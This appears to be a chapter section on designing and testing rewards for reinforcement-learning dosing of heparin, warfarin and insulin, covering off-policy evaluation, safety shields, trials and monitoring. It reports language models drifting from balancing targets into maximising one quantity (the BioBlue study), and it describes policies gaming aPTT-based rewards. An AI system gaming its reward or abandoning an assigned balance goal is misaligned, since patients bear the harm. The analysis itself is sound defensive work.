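Living things also have to keep quantities within limits, a process known as *homeostasis*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal finds something rewarding when it brings the body closer to its needs. They call the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state the *drive*, D, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

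reward = D(now) − D(next)

When reward is the reduction in drive, meaning the distance from an ideal state, food is rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one. If the ideal aPTT were 80 seconds, a dose that brought a patient's aPTT from 130 to 110 would reduce the drive from 50 to 30 and earn 20 points. A dose that took it from 85 to 50 would increase the drive from 5 to 30 and lose 25 points.

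This looks like potential-based shaping, whose terms cancel until almost nothing remains. The difference is that shaping discounts the next state's potential and drive reduction does not. Adding up the discounted rewards over an endless course gives

total = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The policy can't change the starting drive, D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives small. Keramati and Gutkin used this argument to prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable amount to the same goal. If the drive rises from 0 to 30 and then returns to 0, the total falls by 0.3 points with γ = 0.99, whereas under shaping it doesn't change. A reward like the one in *medR*, which has no separate term for survival, would therefore serve its purpose better if it did not discount the second potential.

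A designer can't use the model to find the ideal point. Natural selection shaped an animal's ideal body temperature, but a designer has to find evidence for a clinical target.

Some recent medical systems give a language model the target range as an instruction instead of training it on a reward. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can follow such goals over many steps. In some tasks, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, where too much was as bad as too little. The models often managed this at first but later began to maximise a quantity, sometimes neglecting the others. An explicit hint to keep things in balance helped but did not prevent every failure.

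The cause is uncertain, but a model may start to copy the pattern of its own recent actions and stop responding to the current state. The models were much weaker than today's and the tasks were very simple, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current system would fail. They are still a reason to test a language model on a whole course of treatment, because a short test could end before the drift begins.

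### What medicine can borrow

The fields differ in ways that affect which of their methods would work in a hospital.

| Question | Simulated robots | Plasma | Buildings | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system practise safely? | Yes | Yes, in a simulator | Mostly | In a simulator, then with a safety driver | Only where a good simulator exists |
| Is the scored variable the goal? | Usually | Mostly | Nearly | Often not | Usually a surrogate |
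| How late is the feedback? | Under a second | Under a second | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | Hours for a lab value, years for some outcomes |
| Is failure reversible? | Yes | Usually | Usually | Often not | Often not |
| How much do individuals differ? | Hardly at all | One machine, varying plasma | A lot, but each building stays the same for years | Cars little, roads a lot | A lot, and treatment may last only days |
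| Who sees the fault? | The programmer | The operators | The occupants | Passengers and other road users | Often nobody |

The methods that carry over best to medicine need no experiments on patients. A team can make its reward change more gradually at the limits of the target range, apply the driving checks to its formula, and train with several weights to see how much extra drug each improvement requires. The driving checks take an afternoon and would have caught several of the faults in published clinical rewards.

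Starting with a wide range and narrowing it later is less useful. It helped in the tokamak because a policy that started with a narrow target couldn't find it, but an offline system has less trouble because its records already contain many in-range readings. The tokamak evidence for a demanding reward also comes from a simulator that engineers had checked against a real machine, and few drugs have a simulator that good.

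Medical systems can also hand control back, as building systems do. A building can return to its old controller automatically, but a hospital needs a clinician who is available and knows the patient's recent doses.

Fixing a reward after watching it fail is the hardest method to transfer to medicine. Occupants of a cold building complain the same day, and California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions and each takeover by a safety driver. But a bleed in a patient on heparin may look like a complication of the illness or of surgery. Hospitals would have to look for such harms by comparing bleeds, clots and deaths with those among similar patients on the usual protocol.

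## Testing a reward before it guides care

Harm from a faulty dosing reward can look like ordinary illness, so a team should search for faults before using the policy to treat patients. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a reward that fails on paper should not go to trial.

| Test | Rough cost | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined patients, scored by hand | An afternoon | Wrong signs, units and slopes, and perverse rankings | Whether the lab value matters to patients |
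| Old records | Weeks | A reward that doesn't track death, stroke or bleeding | What happens at doses few patients received |
| Simulated patients | Months | Loopholes, and failures in unfamiliar patients | Harms that the simulator leaves out |
| Randomised trial | Years | The policy's effect on real patients | Rare or late harms, unless the trial is very large |

### Scoring imagined patients

After checking single readings, the team can invent a few whole courses of treatment, including extreme and borderline ones, and ask clinicians to rank them. Knox and colleagues included a similar comparison in their checks of driving rewards. The table ranks five imaginary two-day heparin courses. Each total is the undiscounted sum of Nemati and colleagues' hourly reward. The clinician's ranking is also invented, though most doctors would probably accept it.

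| Course | Clinician's rank | Total reward | Rank by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| aPTT steady at 80 seconds | 1 | +48 | Joint 1 |
| aPTT steady at 59 seconds | 2 | −22 | 5 |
| 80 seconds for 80% of the time, 180 for the rest | 3 | +29 | 3 |
| aPTT steady at 80 seconds, serious bleed on day two | 4 | +48 | Joint 1 |
| aPTT far out of range, death after six hours | 5 | −6 | 4 |

Five courses make ten pairs. The reward ranks five pairs as the clinician does, ties one and reverses four. The mismatches show that the reward has a penalty that is too flat, no term for bleeding and no penalty for death.

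Several clinicians should rank the courses separately, because their disagreements show how closely the reward can be expected to match their rankings. They also need each patient's full clinical record. Clinicians who see only an aPTT chart will probably rank the courses by time in range, and the reward will then pass the test too easily.

This test can't detect a mistake that the clinicians share. Before CAST, a reward for suppressing extra heartbeats would probably have matched most cardiologists' rankings.

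### Comparing the return with what happened to patients

A team can use old records to check the reward against outcomes. The team calculates each past patient's return, or total reward, groups patients from lowest to highest return and plots how many in each group died, bled or had a stroke. Each outcome needs its own plot, since a higher return could go with fewer clots but more bleeds. Plotting the average reward per hour also helps, because the return depends on how long the record lasts.

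Some teams compare the return only with the lab value. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared estimated returns with the share of glucose readings in range and found correlations of 0.80 and 0.73 in two sets of patients. This is a useful check that the reward measures glucose control, but it doesn't show whether patients with higher returns had fewer complications.

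A plot of return against survival can still mislead, because patients who were less ill at the start may both earn higher returns and survive more often. Comparing patients of similar age and severity removes some of this bias. If the link between return and survival disappears within those groups, the reward was probably measuring how ill people were initially.

### Why agreement with the system proves little

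Testing the policy is harder than testing the reward, because the clinicians in the records weren't following the policy. Nemati and colleagues looked for patients whose clinicians happened to give doses similar to those the system recommended. They trained the system on 80% of their 4,470 patients and tested it on the other 900 or so. When they grouped the test doses by distance from the system's recommendation, the doses that matched it were associated with the highest reward throughout the 48 hours.

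This result could appear even if the advice were useless, because some patients are easier to treat. In the one case that the paper plots, the recommendation soon settled at the average heparin dose. If a patient does well on an average dose, the clinician has no reason to change it, so the clinician and the system agree. A patient who responds unpredictably is more likely to need unusual doses, which differ from an average recommendation, and is also more likely to be out of range.

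Suppose 500 easy patients earn a reward of +0.4 an hour on any reasonable dose and receive the recommended dose 80% of the time. Another 500 difficult patients earn −0.6 an hour and receive it 20% of the time. Hours on the recommended dose then average +0.2 and other hours average −0.4, although following the recommendation doesn't change any patient's reward. Nemati and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for how ill patients were. They acknowledge that clinicians' reasons for choosing a dose are often unknown and that the records may lack important information.

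Even a perfect adjustment would not solve the problem that the same reward both trained the policy and graded it. If a typing error had moved the target from 60–100 seconds to 160–200, the system would have recommended very large doses. Patients who had received such doses would have had the longest clotting times and therefore the highest rewards. Agreement with the system would again have correlated with success, and the policy would have passed the test even though it makes people bleed.

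### A heparin study that counted clots and bleeds

Lin and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that patients whose doses matched the advice might have been healthier. They therefore adjusted for age, weight, severity of illness and some medical history, using 2,598 patients from the Boston database and 2,310 from Emory University's hospitals in Atlanta. In both groups, doses further from the advice still went with lower rewards.

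Lin and colleagues also examined clots and bleeds in the Emory patients, using the diagnosis codes that clinical teams entered each day. Patients who received less heparin than the system advised had more clots, and patients who received more had more bleeds. They concluded that following the advice would probably have improved outcomes.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because heparin prevents clots and causes bleeds regardless of what the system recommends. If the system had advised the same dose for everyone, the analysis would probably have found the same two patterns. A better test would be whether clots and bleeds together are least common near the advised dose.

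The published coefficients allow a rough answer, assuming that zero in the model means exact agreement with the advised dose. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the combined risk is lowest very close to the advised dose. But if a clot is twice as bad as a bleed, the best dose is well above the advised one. Statistical uncertainty in the coefficients could shift the best dose by about as much in either direction.

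The measure also averages the differences over a whole course of treatment, so a patient's heparin doses could count as agreeing with the system even if they were below its recommendation in the morning and above it in the afternoon.

Reviewing individual decisions revealed a fault that did not show in the averages. When a patient has had too much heparin, the hospital's protocol can require staff to stop the infusion at once, but the system changed doses smoothly and never recommended an abrupt stop. Lin and colleagues thought the reward might be responsible and suggested a larger penalty for overdosing patients at high risk of bleeding.

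### Estimating a new policy from old doses

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating from old records how a new policy would have performed. The usual method, *importance weighting*, counts a patient more heavily if the new policy would have been likely to choose the doses that the patient received. Each dosing decision has the ratio

(new policy's probability of the dose given) / (clinicians' probability of that dose)

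and a patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole course. The estimate is then

estimated return = Σ(weight × return) / Σ(weight)

Suppose clinicians made one dosing decision for each of ten similar patients, giving eight the low dose and two the high dose. The new policy would choose the high dose 80% of the time.

| Dose | Patients | Clinicians' probability | New policy's probability | Weight | Return |
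|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| High | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | +1 |

The clinicians' average return was −0.6. The weighted returns add up to −2 + 8 = 6 and the weights add up to 10, so the estimate for the new policy is 6/10, or +0.6. The estimate depends mostly on two people. If one of them had scored −1, the estimate would have fallen to −0.2.

A standard measure of this weakness is the *effective sample size*, (Σ weight)² / Σ(weight²). Here it is 100/32.5, so the ten patients provide about as much information as three would. A team that publishes such an estimate should report the effective sample size next to it.

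The problem gets much worse over a long course of treatment, because the ratios multiply. If a policy chooses exactly one dose at each step, a patient who received a different dose even once has a weight of zero. If clinicians match the policy in 90% of hours, independently from hour to hour, about 8% of patients still match after 24 hours and about one in 2,000 after 72. The estimate depends mainly on patients with short records, who may differ from everyone else.

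The weights also assume that the records include everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions. If doctors gave the low dose to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the high-dose patients were healthier than the data suggest. The estimate will then be too high for a policy that gives the high dose more often. In their resampling study, Frost and colleagues found that using regular time steps can also inflate the estimate.

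Lim, Park and Lee (2024) used importance weighting to test their heparin policy on a fifth of 1,911 hospital admissions, or about 380. The estimated return was 3.48 for the policy and −2.47 for clinicians. Moving one hour from out of range into range adds about 2 points, so the gap equals roughly three more hours in range per patient.

The policy could choose only doses that clinicians were at least 30% as likely to give as their most likely dose. This guarantees some overlap with clinicians' choices for each decision, but not for a whole course of treatment. Lim and colleagues also evaluated each policy 500 times during training and reported the version that performed best. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate performance, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Their graphs show how much results varied across five training runs, but not how much they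 would vary with different patients.

The study did not count clots or bleeds, although the policy gave high doses of heparin more often than clinicians did. A return computed from the aPTT can't show whether any drop in clots would be worth the extra bleeds. Lim and colleagues list the aPTT-only reward as a limitation.

A team could put bleeds or deaths into the weighted formula in place of the return. This would be a much better test, but few data sets contain enough of these events. If 5% of 380 patients bled, there would be 19 bleeds, only a few of them in patients with substantial weights. Grading the policy with a second reward, as in *medR*, doesn't solve the problem either, because that reward also needs to be checked against outcomes.

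### The warfarin study

Petch and colleagues avoided importance weighting because it can produce over-optimistic estimates. They developed their warfarin policy with 22,502 patients from three trials and tested it on 5,730 patients from a fourth, which covered 903 clinics in 44 countries. They compared clinics rather than individual patients because a difficult patient can cause both a bad INR and disagreement with the system, and averaging over a clinic reduces the effect of any one patient. They also counted only the doses given before a patient's first stroke or major bleed, so doctors' reactions to the event couldn't affect the result.

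Each 10% rise in a clinic's agreement with the policy went with 6.8 percentage points more time in range. The 95% interval for the accompanying 11% fall in strokes, other dislodged clots and major bleeds runs from 2% to 19% in the results section. (The abstract has 0% to 19%, which doesn't fit its own p-value.)

Clinics that dose warfarin well might also give better care in general. To test whether this explained the result, Petch and colleagues looked at 9,467 patients at the same clinics who were taking dabigatran, a blood thinner that doesn't need INR-based dosing. If it did, these patients should also have had fewer strokes and bleeds at clinics that agreed more with the policy. They had 4% fewer for each 10% rise in agreement, but this difference could be due to chance.

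This is a clever check that other teams should copy, but the 11% and 4% reductions are not clearly different. If the two groups are treated as independent, the ratio of the two effects has a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 1.04, so part of the apparent benefit could still come from better general care.

The study also included two deliberately bad policies, one that never changed the dose and one that chose dose changes at random. An evaluation method that gives either of them a high score is faulty, and adding such policies takes almost no effort. The researchers also reviewed recommendations that looked strange, such as a higher dose for a patient whose INR was already too high. They found that in these cases a clinician had paused warfarin and then restarted it.

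| Study | Patients tested | Method | Adjusted for patient differences | Clinical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemati and colleagues | About 900 | Reward by distance from advice | No | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to 4,908 | Regression on distance from advice | Yes | Clots and bleeds, at Emory |
| Lim and colleagues | About 380 admissions | Importance weighting | Through the weights | None |
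| Petch and colleagues | 5,730 | Comparison of clinics | Yes | Strokes, other clots, major bleeds |

Studies still rarely count clinical events. The systematic review *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (2025) covered 14 studies with 122,400 patients. Only three reported any safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

The review's most impressive figure is an 80.8% rate of "excellent responders" with reinforcement learning, against 41.6% with ordinary practice. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* defines an excellent responder as a valve-surgery patient whose INR never rose above 3.0 and was between 1.8 and 2.5 at discharge. Both conditions are based on lab values. The 80.8% figure must also be a prediction, because clinicians had chosen the doses for the patients in the test data.

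### Trying the policy on unfamiliar simulated patients

Unlike records, a simulator can show what happens when a policy makes every decision itself. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2026 test bed for the common problem that a policy may be used on patients whose bodies respond differently from those it trained on.

The simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump, each in children, adolescents and adults. The researchers tested eight algorithms designed to stay within safety limits. They trained each policy on one simulated patient in one-day episodes, then tested it for seven days on nine others. These patients differed in features that the policy couldn't observe directly, such as how strongly insulin lowered their glucose.

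Researchers wanted the algorithms to keep patients in range more than 80% of the time, with an average Kovatchev risk below 5. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both goals, with 83% to 89% of time in range. All seven missed both goals on new patients, as time in range fell to between 74% and 78% and risk rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm got no worse, but only because it had done badly from the start, with 37% of time in range.

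Training on a single patient is an extreme case, and a policy trained on hundreds would probably lose less. The result still shows that a policy that meets a safety limit in training may not meet it for the next patient.

The researchers then added a *shield*, a separate program that checks each action before the patient receives it. The shield forecasts glucose for each insulin dose the policy prefers and makes a dose less likely to be chosen if its forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and gives carbohydrate.

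For type 1 diabetes, the shield added 3 to 8 percentage points of time in range for six algorithms and did not help the other two. For type 2 diabetes with a pump, the largest gain was 14 points. Without a pump, time in range rose for every algorithm, but for three of them glucose also swung more widely, which time in range alone would not show. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse because it overcorrected high glucose, caused a low and then recommended food.

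The paper proves that an action the shield allows is unlikely to cause low glucose if the forecasts are accurate enough. They were accurate enough in the simulator, where the average error was 2.8 mg/dL over the next two hours. Real patients are much harder to predict. Wang and colleagues' patient model had an average error of 2.1 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL) when forecasting glucose in hospital records up to a day ahead. The longer forecast explains part of the gap, but a 10 mg/dL safety margin would offer little protection against errors of that size. The shield also discourages most risky actions rather than blocking them, so the policy can sometimes still choose one.

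### Trials of insulin dosing in hospital

Before a trial, a hospital can show clinicians the system's advice while they remain responsible for the dose. Wang and colleagues did this with 20 people with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians reviewed the advice twice, at least two weeks apart, and the share they were willing to adopt rose to 77.5% at the second review. The researchers interpret this as growing trust, but trust can grow even when the advice hasn't improved, so adoption is a poor measure of quality.

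An expert panel had also set insulin doses for 40 patients without knowing which plans came from the computer. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. This is decent evidence that the advice was sensible, but the comparison measures agreement with experts, not patients' health.

Wang and colleagues then treated 16 hospital patients for five days. Average glucose from finger-prick tests, the main endpoint, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, time below range stayed close to 1%, and nobody had a severe low. But the trial had no comparison group, and the patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so ordinary treatment would probably have helped them too.

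*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a later trial from an overlapping team, randomly assigned 149 patients in three Chinese hospitals to an AI system or to senior specialists for five days. Time in range, the main endpoint, averaged 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +8.0 percentage points, and its lower end was within the trial's limit of 6 points worse. The system therefore did about as well as experienced doctors, which would be valuable in a hospital that has few of them. The paper describes the system as machine learning, not specifically as RL.

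Ying and colleagues also counted very high and very low glucose readings, ketones in the blood and other adverse events. Nobody in either group had glucose below 40 mg/dL or ketoacidosis, but with only 75 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% per five-day stay. Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. The trial can't show whether the advice was very good or the doctors weren't checking it closely.

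In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found only seven, covering several kinds of AI. One had six participants, who used the new system for a week. The trials measured glucose control, insulin doses, safety, adherence and acceptance. They showed no increase in severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, but were too small and short to measure effects on eyesight, kidneys or survival.

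*AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported better time in range for warfarin in a randomised trial of 624 people after heart-valve replacement. The software tested predicts doses with a neural network for sequences and does not use RL. A planned randomised trial of RL for warfarin never started, and Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Reinforcement Learning for Warfarin Dosing*, lists no participants. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* describes an RL system for insulin after heart surgery that researchers have compared with recorded care but not yet used at the bedside.

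No published trial of RL-guided dosing seems to have been large enough to test whether it reduces deaths, strokes or serious bleeds. One reason is the number of patients needed. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in bleeding from 5% to 4%, a trial needs about 6,700 patients in each group. Ying and colleagues planned for 142 in total because their outcome was time in range, which varies less and can be measured in every patient. A large trial of heparin or warfarin dosing would be expensive, but hospitals treat enough patients with these drugs to make it possible.

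### Warning signs once the system is in use

Rare harms may appear only after many hospitals have adopted a system, and they are hard to spot from month to month. Suppose a hospital treats 100 heparin patients a month and normally sees five serious bleeds. An alarm set at ten bleeds a month would go off by chance about once every two and a half years. If the policy doubled the bleeding rate, the alarm would still fail to go off in nearly half of months. Doses and test times change sooner and are easier to count, so tracking them can give an earlier warning.

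| Sign | Possible fault | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return rises but deaths, strokes and bleeds don't fall | The policy is improving the score and not the patient | The benefit is late or rare | Outcomes in similar patients on the usual protocol |
| Fewer tests per patient | Old results are earning credit | Patients are more stable | Extra tests at random times |
| Rising doses | The policy is buying small lab gains with more drug | Patients are heavier or more ill | Doses in patients of similar weight and severity |
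| Readings crowd one limit | The reward is nearly flat inside the range, or one side costs too little | The designer wanted a margin on the other side | The spread of readings before and after launch |

Random extra tests are especially useful because the policy can't control their timing. If reported time in range is 85% but only 70% of the random tests are in range, the reported figure is wrong. A small sample of patients is enough, so the burden of extra blood tests can stay low.

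Crowding is also simple to measure. If aPTT readings were spread evenly between 60 and 100 seconds, one in eight would fall between 95 and 100. If the share rises to one in three, a small error could give many patients too much heparin, even though time in range may look excellent.

The hospital should also track how often clinicians override the advice. A sudden rise may mean the system is failing with a new kind of patient. A fall to almost zero may mean clinicians have stopped checking the advice and can't be relied on to catch a bad dose.

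The team should decide before launch which findings would make it suspend the system and who has the authority to do so. Clinicians need to keep practising with the ordinary protocol because they will have to take over when the system stops.
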